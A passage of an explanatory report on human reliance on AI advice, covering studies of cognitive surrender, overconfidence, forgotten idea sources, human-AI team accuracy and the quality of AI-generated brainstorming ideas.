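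Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found much better results with questions from the American law-school admission test. Eighty university students, in groups of twenty, each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, a 2025 model that was right on six of the questions and wrong on four. Students who saw only the model's answer chose it 62.5% of the time when it was right, and found the correct answer 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. Students who also saw the model's explanation did so 89.2% and 47.5% of the time, respectively.

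With the model's explanations, the students got 72.5% of the questions right, more than the model alone (60%) or students who had explanations written by human experts (55.5%). They also rated their own understanding the highest, so in this case the feeling of understanding matched performance. But they failed to correct more than half of the model's mistakes.

In another of the paper's experiments, participants became more confident after seeing an AI's explanation, but not more accurate. Twenty-seven master's students worked on visual puzzles in which they had to infer the missing panel of a grid. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw an AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they also saw an explanation, which was either text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) or a heatmap from an image-recognition model. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61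 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, whereas readers have to translate a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. A broader possibility is that explanations help when readers can check them, which would also cover the engineering problems. A law-school question contains nearly everything needed to answer it. A student who reads that an argument depends on some assumption can check this against the argument, but a high-school graduate who reads that two terms in an equation cancel may have to take it on trust.

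Palod's team asked people how familiar they were with each problem, and the results give this idea some support. On problems people thought they might solve given time, those who saw the one-sided argument judged 61.0% of answers correctly, compared with 47.4% for those who saw only the answer. On problems they could not solve, the figures were 51.2% and 46.7%, and more than half of the answers they accepted based on the argument were wrong.

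These subgroups are small, and the experiments differ in other ways that could matter. ChatGPT-5 may write better explanations than the older models. The students who answered the law-school questions chose among several options, while Palod's participants only accepted or rejected an answer. But if checking makes the difference, the parent was better able to check than most of Palod's participants, because her notes already contained the car counts she needed to test the model's sentence.

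### Illusions of understanding in science

Scientists' training in checking things may not fully protect them from overestimating their own understanding. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, a philosophical paper that builds on Keil's experiments, argues that scientists too think their understanding is more detailed and coherent than it is. Messeri and Crockett expect AI to make the problem worse, and they distinguish three illusions.

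Messeri and Crockett describe three illusions that scientists who use AI tools may have. The first is the illusion of explanatory depth. A scientist whose model predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy may believe that she understands it, but a model can predict well and bear little relation to the process that produced the data. The second is the illusion of exploratory breadth, which can affect a whole field. Researchers think they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools are good at testing. The third is the illusion of objectivity, in which scientists believe that a tool represents no point of view, or all of them, when it reflects its developers and its training data. Messeri and Crockett fear a science in which "we produce more but understand less".

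They also argue that better models would not cure these illusions, because misplaced trust causes them too, not only the models' errors. A more capable system would earn more trust, and so might strengthen the illusions. Their point about depth, published in March 2024, has held up well, since even a system that was never wrong could leave its users unable to explain anything. But a lack of understanding is an illusion only if people don't notice it, and the mathematicians who face AI-written proofs they can't follow have been quite open about that. The point about breadth depends more on what the tools can do, and tools that can test more kinds of hypothesis should narrow the gap. Most of the evidence for these illusions also comes from the public and students, not from scientists using AI in their own fields.

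The clearest objection comes from a reply to a related essay on scientists' illusions by Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026). *Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding* argues that the essay mistakes the limits of individuals for failures of science as a whole. The same could be said against Messeri and Crockett's worry about individual scientists, since co-authors and reviewers catch some of what those scientists miss. In *Bounded Understanding Is Still Understanding*, Yu, Ariens and Vanhasbroeck (2026) add that scientists do better to call partial understanding bounded than illusory, because they can then specify which question their analysis answers.

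Messeri and Crockett can accept much of this. They too think that people know more by dividing intellectual labour, and they worry about breadth because the colleagues who should catch a mistake may be relying on the same tools. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) adds that nobody can confirm an AI's reliability without a check that is at least partly independent of the AI, and that until such a check exists, confirming reliability requires people who understand the subject. Mathematicians can use Lean to verify a proof, but most sciences have nothing like it.

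How scientists use the tools matters too. *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability* is a reply to a later article by the same two authors. It accepts their criticism of using language models in place of human participants, but argues that the models can make it easier to study a more diverse range of real people. In *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, Stuart argues that AI can increase scientists' understanding when they use it to build their own skills. Neither paper shows that scientists will choose these uses over quicker ones.

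### Forgetting where an idea came from

A person may remember an idea and forget who supplied it. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 adults in the United States and Britain for five short ideas on each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then for a sentence about each idea. For half of the ideas and half of the sentences, the participants used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. About a week later, they saw their sentences again, mixed with others they had never seen. For each one they recognised, they said whether they had used AI to come up with the idea and whether they had used it to write the sentence.

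People correctly identified the source of an idea 92.4% of the time when they had done everything themselves, 79.3% when they had used AI for both the idea and the sentence, and 64.0% when they had used it only to write up their own idea. When they had taken an idea from the AI and written the sentence themselves, they were right 37.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random, because they usually claimed the AI's idea as their own. They were nearly as sure of these answers as of the others, at 80 on a 100-point scale compared with 85 for work done without AI, and were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

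The test showed people their sentences but not the original ideas, and more than half of them said writing style could help them decide. Many probably inferred that if a sentence sounded like them, the idea in it was theirs. Someone rereading an old letter or report is often in the same position. Fluency may add to the confusion, since people can take a thought that is easy to process as one they produced.

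The ideas were only a few words long and concerned problems the researchers had chosen, so people may remember more accurately where ideas they care about came from. Zindulka and colleagues also had no group that worked with a human partner. Earlier research found that people unknowingly claim each other's ideas after brainstorming, so they may be no more likely to claim a chatbot's ideas than a colleague's.

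Forgetting the source of an idea does little harm if a person has integrated the idea. Someone who can derive Pythagoras' theorem doesn't need to remember who taught it to her. But a person's only reason to believe an unintegrated idea is often that she trusts its source, and if she has forgotten the source, she can't reconsider whether to trust it.

Suppose that two months after writing her letter, the parent reads that language models often overstate the benefits of traffic schemes. If she remembers that the model suggested traffic evaporation, she can go back and check the idea, but if she remembers it as her own conclusion, she won't think the warning applies. She may also assume that she had good reasons for it and has forgotten them, and when a neighbour disagrees, she'll defend it as her own. She has no reason to open the old chat, which would show her where the phrase came from.

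## Accepting an answer without weighing it

The parent copied the model's sentence about traffic evaporation into her letter without asking whether it was true of her street. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition and deliberation. It is easy to confuse with two more reasonable habits.

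### Surrender, offloading and deference

Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to a tool while still directing and judging the whole. People do it when they write a shopping list or use a calculator. The parent would have been offloading if she had asked the model how many extra cars a minute the next road would get and compared the answer with what she knew of that road. In *Cognitive Surrender*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) says that someone who offloads still owns the answer, while someone who surrenders feels that there is nothing left to check. Both can involve the same question and reply, so it is often impossible to tell from a transcript which one happened.

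Justified deference is harder to separate from surrender. The patient who finishes her antibiotics on her doctor's advice doesn't weigh the advice itself, but she has some grounds for trusting the doctor on such questions. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) proposes that people defer by default to an AI system known to be more reliable than they are, unless the question lies outside the area where the system has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has evidence the system probably didn't consider. At least two of these exceptions applied to the parent. Nobody had tested the model on predicting the traffic in her street, and she remembered the gas company's roadworks, which the model had no information about.

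Surrender describes how a person arrived at an answer. Whether she was justified in accepting it depends on her grounds for trusting the source, so she can surrender and still be justified. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Nave says in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026) that if the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". A useful question is whether she would have held back if she had asked the same system about something it was bad at.

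### An assistant that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave used puzzles in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but the answer that first comes to mind is ten cents, which would make the bat alone cost $1.10.

Participants attempted seven such puzzles. Most had a chat window running GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short rationale each time. The split was random and roughly equal. Across three studies and a small online replication, 1,372 people completed 9,593 trials.

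In Study 1, 359 people took part in a university laboratory, 121 of them without the assistant. Participants with the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The table shows the share of puzzles that people solved in Study 1 and in Study 3, which added a group that received money and feedback. The last two columns include puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

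| | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no incentives | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In Study 3, people in the incentive group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They overruled 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed right answers slightly more often, so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. But when the assistant was wrong, they still did almost 19 points worse than similarly motivated people working alone. Because the incentive group got both the money and the feedback, the study can't show which helped.

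In Study 2, a time limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut accuracy without the assistant from 46.9% to 32.6%, but people followed the assistant's wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). When Shaw and Nave pooled all the studies, however, they found that people under time pressure who consulted the assistant and got a wrong answer overruled it and found the right one only 6.2% of the time.

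Access to the assistant also raised confidence. In Study 1, people with the assistant rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100, against 65.3 for those without it, and the number of wrong answers they received made no significant difference to that rating. In Study 3, where people rated their confidence after every puzzle, the rise was smaller, from 77.5 to 82.2. Some of the increase was warranted, since the assistant's good answers helped more than its bad ones hurt. Averaging the two columns for Study 1 gives about 51% correct, five percentage points more than people scored alone, even though the assistant was wrong half the time.

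Press reports give two figures for how often people accept wrong answers. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports 80%, rounded from 79.8% in Study 1. Others report 73%, rounded from a pooled 73.2% that includes people working against the clock and people paid for accuracy. In the other pooled cases, people overruled the assistant and were either right (19.7%) or still wrong (7.1%). Both headline figures count only puzzles on which people chose to consult the assistant. Of the Study 1 puzzles where it would be wrong, people consulted it on 52.8%, and so accepted a wrong answer from it on about 42%.

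Calling all of this surrender goes somewhat beyond the data, because Shaw and Nave did not directly observe whether people scrutinized the assistant's answers. They counted a person as surrendering if she consulted the assistant and gave its wrong answer, which was always the tempting one. Someone who had already thought of ten cents before the assistant gave the same answer would count, although she might have written ten cents anyway. So would someone who tried to check the answer and made a mistake. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm because it compares people with how they would have done alone.

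People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

### When nobody says "I don't know"

A person who can't judge an answer can also decline to give one, but the puzzles did not measure this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The AI assistant was Step 3.5 Flash, a 2026 model, and the researchers chose questions that it nearly always got wrong.

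In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could ask it. In another, AI access raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Paying people for right answers and charging them for wrong ones made them consult the AI a little less and answer more accurately. But even with a reminder of the stakes before each question, only 8% of responses were "I don't know", compared with 41% without AI. Showing the advice automatically, as search engines now do, had much the same effect as letting people ask for it.

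Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may change how much people think they need to know before they answer. A simpler explanation is that participants believed the assistant, so they thought they had the answer and had no reason to decline. If so, their mistake was to trust it about the uniforms, and they stopped saying "I don't know" as a result. That is still a problem, because other people rely on those responses to decide where to look harder.

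### When accepting an answer is reasonable

Philosophers have a track-record argument that you should defer completely to a source that is right more often than you are, because mixing in your own opinion will tend to make you wrong more often. Lange rejects complete deference, partly because the source may have missed something you know.

Suppose an AI is right with probability *p*. A user who accepts everything is then right with probability *p* as well. A user who checks every answer catches half of the errors and replaces them with the right answer, but she also talks herself out of 5% of the answers that were correct. Checking therefore changes her accuracy by 0.5(1 − *p*) − 0.05*p*. For a thousand answers, this gives:

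| AI is right | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy with checking | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 25 | 72.5% | +22.5 |
| 80% | 100 | 40 | 86.0% | +6.0 |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 90.5% | +0.5 |
| 98% | 10 | 49 | 94.1% | −3.9 |

The break-even point is just under 91%. Above it, she has so few errors to find that her own false alarms outnumber them.

More generally, checking raises accuracy only if the user is more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, where *p* is the proportion of the AI's answers that are right. If the AI is right half the time, she only needs to be more likely to overturn a wrong answer than a right one. If it is right 98% of the time, she must be more than 49 times as likely. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that she spoils 5% of the right answers. Someone who spoiled only 1%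 would about break even with an AI that is right 98% of the time.

When the assistant was wrong, participants in Shaw and Nave's incentive group overruled it and found the right answer 37.1% of the time. When it was right, they overruled it 7.8% of the time. At those rates, second-guessing the assistant would have improved their accuracy only if it was right less than about 83% of the time. The puzzles were short, the answers were easy to verify, and the participants had money at stake.

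How often a user rejects correct answers depends on how she checks them. If she only rereads an answer to see whether it sounds right, she will often reject correct ones. If she asks the model to show its arithmetic and runs it through a calculator, she will rarely reject a correct sum. Better checks usually take longer, and *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes this trade-off in a formal model in which a worker can do a task herself, delegate it, or delegate it and check the result. Obvious errors are quick to find, but finding deeper ones may require redoing the work or consulting an expert.

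### How people do in practice

If people often fail to reach the required ratio, a person working with a good AI should do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this pattern in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. Most of the systems were not language models, and a human made the final decision in more than 95% of cases.

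Vaccaro and colleagues measured the differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54), but better than either alone when the person was stronger (*g* = 0.46).

They illustrate this with experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time on every task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. The required ratio was 2.7 in both tasks, but only the people classifying birds met it, presumably because people who know a subject are also better at telling when the AI is wrong.

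The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose among fixed options. In tasks where they created something, the combination did slightly better than either alone, though the gain (0.19) rested on only 34 results and could be due to chance. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the teams, because researchers learn which partner was better only after the experiment, and picking the higher of two noisy scores slightly overstates how well that partner performs.

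Later results for generative AI look similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and code the studies. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone (0.53) but did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage, so some coding errors probably remain.

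In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for model errors that people could have caught. They tested GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, on questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the majority answer of several people was right on 49.9%. The model was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9%. Choosing between the two answers by how confident the model and the people were raised accuracy only to 69.3%, because the model was often about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

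They also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, to the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, the improvement was small enough to be chance. The model made these errors without anyone planting them, so the planted errors in Shaw and Nave's study can't fully explain why people are bad at catching an AI's mistakes.

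### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation counts right answers and treats all mistakes as equal. At 98% reliability the checker corrects 10 errors and spoils 49 right answers, which is worthwhile if a missed error does more than five times as much harm as a spoiled answer, as it easily might with a drug dose.

It also leaves out the understanding people gain by checking. Checking the sentence about traffic would have prepared the parent for the councillor's question, even if the sentence had turned out to be right. People who never check may also lose the ability to do so, which a later section discusses.

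Mistakes that many users share do more harm than average accuracy suggests. Suppose forty parents each work out the effect of a closure on their own and write to the councillor, and eight get it wrong. The councillor will notice that the letters disagree. If all forty ask the same model and it is wrong, their letters will contain the same mistake, and she may take their agreement as confirmation. A parent who checks the model's answer may be slightly less accurate on average but still help the council, because she might be the one who finds the error. Individual users have little reason to consider this benefit to others.

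The hardest problem is that users don't know *p*, which varies from question to question and even within one reply. A current model is very likely to be right about what traffic evaporation means and much less likely to be right about how much of it the parent's street will see, but the two claims appear in the same sentence and tone. Shaw told The Capitol Forum that this can turn offloading into surrender when people find that an AI is excellent at coding, say, come to trust it, and then rely on it for questions where its record is much worse.

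The share of errors that people catch also doesn't stay fixed as the AI improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the pay needed to keep reviewers attentive rises sharply as errors become rare. Dell'Acqua made a similar argument in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* about recruiters who use algorithmic recommendations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when doing so took extra work. A reviewer who has stopped paying attention neither corrects wrong answers nor spoils right ones, so her accuracy is the same as if she had accepted everything, and the danger is that other people think she is checking.

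### Better assistants than the rigged one

GPT-4o's age matters less here because Shaw and Nave scripted its mistakes. A real assistant would probably make such mistakes less often now, since the leading models of late 2026 should solve puzzles of this kind almost every time.

If people behaved as they did in Study 1, they would solve 71.0% of the puzzles on which the assistant was right and 31.5% of the others. They would do better with the assistant than without it if it was right more than about 36% of the time. With an assistant that was right 98% of the time, they would solve about 70% of the puzzles, while someone who always asked it and copied its answer would solve 98%. On puzzles like these, people with a good assistant would therefore lose far more accuracy by not consulting it than by trusting it too much.

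The rate at which people accepted wrong answers may not carry over so simply. From using ChatGPT elsewhere, participants presumably expected it to be right about simple arithmetic, as it mostly is, and nobody warned them that this version had been sabotaged. Someone who expected it to be right 95% of the time had good reason to accept its answers. The incentive group overruled it more often, which fits this reading, because they could learn from feedback that their expectations were wrong. They had at most six earlier puzzles to learn from. With an assistant that errs once in fifty answers, people would get even less warning, so they might well accept a larger share of its errors but far fewer errors overall. None of these experiments tested an assistant like that.

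Strong models still get some kinds of question wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on three models from 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models were often right about most of the films, but all three got the hardest question wrong. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in law, health, business and other fields, and Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% correctly.

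A user's risk also depends on how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could decline. On the same test, Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. It mostly declined the rest or answered them in part. Even if it answered only half of all questions correctly, it would give about two wrong answers for every fifty right ones, so a user could reasonably accept most of its answers. Shaw and Nave's assistant never declined and gave its wrong answers with full confidence.

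## Brainstorming and the quality of ideas

The parent who asked a model for twenty ways to make the road safer was brainstorming, a technique that the advertising executive Alex Osborn popularised in the 1950s. Osborn told people to aim for as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on each other's suggestions and leave criticism for later. Over decades of research, psychologists found that people mostly don't brainstorm best in groups, although Osborn thought they would.

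### What people lose by brainstorming together

In 1987 Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe compared the ideas of groups who brainstormed together with the pooled ideas of the same number of people working alone. The people working alone produced more ideas, mainly because only one member of a group can speak at a time. While the others wait, they forget their ideas or decide not to mention them. Some people also make less effort when others are doing the work, or keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, but these factors mattered less.

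A few years later, David Jansson and Steven Smith found that seeing an example first can limit the ideas people come up with afterward, an effect they called design fixation. They gave engineers and engineering students design problems and showed some participants a sample solution with known flaws. Those who saw the sample tended to copy its features, including the flawed ones. One task, to design a spill-proof coffee cup, ruled out straws and mouthpieces, but people who had seen a sample with both were more likely to include them anyway.

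A chatbot avoids the worst problem of group brainstorming, since it never talks over anyone and few people are embarrassed in front of it. But a user who starts by asking it for ideas gets a screen full of examples and can easily put in less effort.

*Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) describes an experiment in which 75 students spent ten minutes listing ways to reduce food waste. About half of them could press a button to get three ideas at a time from GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, and copy any they liked into their own list. Counting the copied ideas, these students had longer lists than those working alone (a median of seven ideas compared with five) and covered more categories (five compared with three). Judges also rated their best ideas as more novel and more useful. But they wrote slightly fewer ideas of their own (four compared with five), and those ideas were no better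 than the ones from students without AI. A difference of one idea is near the limit of what a study this small can detect.

Several students said the model had inspired them. How stimulated they felt correlated with the length of the combined list, but had no clear relation to the number or quality of their own ideas. One described the session as "less Brainstorming, more likely a reading task", and another felt that the AI was governing their thoughts. The experiment compared students who used GPT-3.5 with students who worked alone. Diehl and Stroebe's work suggests that two students working separately and pooling their lists would be a harder comparison, and such a pair might well have matched a student with GPT-3.5.

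### What the best idea depends on

People who brainstorm can throw away the bad ideas, so the quality of the best idea usually matters more than the average. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that improve the best idea: more ideas, a higher average quality, and more variation in quality. More variation helps because a terrible idea does no more harm than a mediocre one if both are thrown away.

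Suppose the quality of the parent's own ideas follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If she thinks of ten, the best will score about 1.54 on average. Now suppose a model gives her a hundred ideas that are better on average (a mean of 0.5) but vary less (a standard deviation of 0.7). The best of a hundred draws from a bell curve will average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the model's best idea should score 0.5 + 0.7 × 2.51, or about 2.26. She would need about fifty ideas of her own to do as well.

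That assumes the hundred ideas are all distinct. If they amount to ten distinct ideas in different words, the expected best is 0.5 + 0.7 × 1.54 = 1.58, hardly better than what she had without the model. (The next section covers how much AI ideas repeat one another.) She would do better to keep both lists, because if her ten ideas and the model's ten are unrelated, the best of the twenty should score about 1.84.

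The calculation also assumes that she can recognise the best idea. Let *r* be the correlation between her estimate of an idea's quality and its true quality, where 1 means she judges perfectly and 0 means her choice is no better than random. If her estimates also follow a bell curve, the idea she picks will be, on average, only *r* times as far above the mean as the best one.

| How well she judges (*r*) | Ten of her own | A hundred from the model | A hundred that amount to ten |
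|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 2.26 | 1.58 |
| 0.7 | 1.08 | 1.73 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 1.03 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A higher average helps everyone, but having more ideas, or more variation in their quality, helps only people who can tell good ideas from bad. A person may also judge her own ideas more accurately than the model's, because she knows why she had them and what they depend on. Suppose *r*, the correlation between her ratings and the ideas' actual quality, is 0.7 for her own ten ideas and 0.3 for the model's hundred. The expected quality of the idea she picks is then 1.08 from her list and 1.03 from the model's. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether people can judge an idea they have only read about.

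### Products that people said they would buy

The best evidence that AI ideas are better on average comes from consumer products. Terwiesch and colleagues randomly selected 200 ideas from a 2021 course, held before chatbots were common. Its 50 MBA students had proposed products for college students that would cost no more than $50, such as a high-heeled shoe whose heel folds down for walking. The researchers generated another 200 ideas with the original March 2023 version of GPT-4, and for half of these they included six successful ideas from earlier courses in the prompt. About twenty college-age Americans then rated each idea on a five-point scale from "definitely would not purchase" to "definitely would purchase", and the researchers converted the ratings to a percentage.

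The students' ideas averaged 40.4%, while GPT-4's averaged 46.4% without the examples and 49.3% with them. Of the 40 highest-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4 and five from students, so an AI idea was seven times as likely to be in the top tenth. Ratings varied by about the same amount within each set, so GPT-4's advantage among the top ideas came mostly from its higher average.

GPT-4's writing style can't account for its lead of six to nine percentage points over the students. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the students' ideas in its own style and showed both versions to new raters, none of whom saw the same idea twice. The rewriting raised the average by less than one point, which could be chance, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 2.3 points. However, the students were probably good at pitching already, so a weaker writer might gain more.

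Raters found GPT-4's ideas slightly less novel than the students' (about 36%, against 41%). The students and GPT-4 had equal numbers of ideas above the median on both novelty and purchase intent. Student ideas that differed more from anything GPT-4 had suggested tended to score lower on purchase intent. That pattern doesn't seem to hold for every task. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) found that when people listed uses for everyday objects, responses that differed more from what 66 models had offered scored higher on originality, though original uses may not be good ones.

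Nobody in the product study built or bought any of the products. Stated purchase intent is one of the better early predictors of a product's value, but a student who reads a paragraph about a shoe with a folding heel can only tell whether she'd like it, not whether the hinge would hold. The study also had people and GPT-4 work separately, so it didn't directly test what people do with an AI's ideas.

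### Higher marks without better reasons

In November 2025, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026, *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*) asked 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan to recommend how the university could get its alumni to notice and buy its branded merchandise. The students had 45 minutes, including some preliminary exercises. Some could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, some first played a short game that taught causal reasoning, some had both, and some had neither. The game taught students to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each link should hold, and say when it would not. Students without this training answered the same game questions with no instruction or feedback.

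Two of the study's twelve authors work at OpenAI, a third contributed while employed there, and a fourth was a paid contractor. Renda writes in *Better evaluations with ChatGPT. Critical thinking broadens ideas*, the university's own account, that the study grew out of a collaboration with the company. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people who graded the recommendations did not know which students had used ChatGPT.

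These markers were twenty trained master's students, and three of them scored each text. On a scale of 1 to 5, access to ChatGPT raised scores by 0.86 from a base of 2.09. It also brought the recommendations closer in content to those of a marketing professor, the manager of the merchandise shop and an expert alumnus. The causal training did not raise scores, whether or not students had ChatGPT.

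GPT-5 scored the reasoning in the texts, and these scores show a different pattern. ChatGPT made the arguments more coherent, by about 0.45 standard deviations, but on its own it did not lead students to explain why their plan would work or to state what would prove it wrong. The training raised scores for explaining why the plan would work by about 0.55 standard deviations, and for stating what would prove it wrong by about 0.85. Students who had both ChatGPT and the training did somewhat better still on all these measures.

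Two of the measures are close to the tests of an integrated idea described earlier in this report. A student who can say why alumni would buy a fountain pen but not a hoodie, and which sales figures would change her mind, has an idea and not just a phrase. The students who had only ChatGPT got much better marks, but their texts didn't show more of this reasoning. They may have been able to give reasons if asked, since a 180-word recommendation has little room for them.

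Among otherwise similar texts, those that explained mechanisms or gave conditions for failure tended to score lower, as did those whose main idea was further from everyone else's. The marking scheme was probably more responsible for this than the markers were. To get top marks, a student had to list several ways of reaching alumni, such as reunion events and referral schemes, and several ways of making it easier to buy, such as mobile checkout and international shipping. The scheme gave no credit for explaining why any of these would work, and each sentence about when a plan might fail left less room for another tactic.

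Polish accounts for only part of ChatGPT's benefit. The gain fell from 0.86 to 0.36 when the researchers controlled for coherence, the number and variety of ideas, and features of style. The split between presentation and substance is rough, because a text with more ideas in a sensible order is arguably better in substance too.

Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that trained students keep using the skill even when they could leave the task to ChatGPT. That may be right, but just before starting the task, the trained students also saw a reminder to use what they had learned, and some could have passed it on to ChatGPT as an instruction. The researchers did not track whether the students or ChatGPT did the reasoning. They also assigned whole classes to each condition, only thirteen in all, so the smaller differences are less certain than a sample of 1,053 suggests. An effect as large as 0.86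 is unlikely to come from a few unusual classes.

### Ideas that lost their appeal when people tried them

In both studies, raters judged proposals that nobody had carried out. One way to find out how much this matters is to use research ideas, because other researchers can carry them out and look at the results.

In an earlier study, Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang of Stanford University asked experts to rate ideas for research on language models, some from other experts and some from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The raters preferred the agent's ideas. For the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea from a topic the researcher had chosen. Nineteen received human ideas and 24 received the agent's, without being told which. They could change details of the experiments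 but not the core method. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which four or five new reviewers read without knowing where the idea came from.

The table gives average scores out of ten for the same 43 ideas, first as proposals and then as finished projects.

| | Human, proposed | Human, carried out | AI, proposed | AI, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
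| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects that difference could be chance. The study shows that the AI ideas lost the lead they had on paper, but it doesn't show that they were worse.

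Part of the explanation is that reviewers of a proposal tend to assume it will work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting if the experiments showed a significant improvement. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether they did, and also noticed missing comparisons, weak measures and heavy computing requirements that reviewers of the proposals had rarely mentioned. The fall in the AI ideas' novelty ratings is harder to explain, since carrying out an idea can't make it less original. Perhaps a full paper made it easier to see what the idea resembled.

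Some proposals also included steps that proved impractical. An AI idea called "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" won praise for its plan to have native speakers judge the results. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a reviewer then complained that no people had checked the output. Six AI ideas and no human ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, but the gap remained when Si and colleagues left those six out.

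The people carrying out AI ideas also spent less time on them, an average of 94 hours compared with 113. Reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good and equally faithful to the original idea, so lack of effort probably isn't the main reason. The ideas were all about ways of prompting language models, a narrow field.

Scores for the proposals were mostly only weakly related to scores for the finished projects, which may be the most worrying result for someone choosing from a list. In terms of the earlier calculation, *r* was low even though the judges were experts. Among the AI ideas, those that seemed more exciting as proposals tended to be less exciting once carried out.

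### Newer models and better ways to choose

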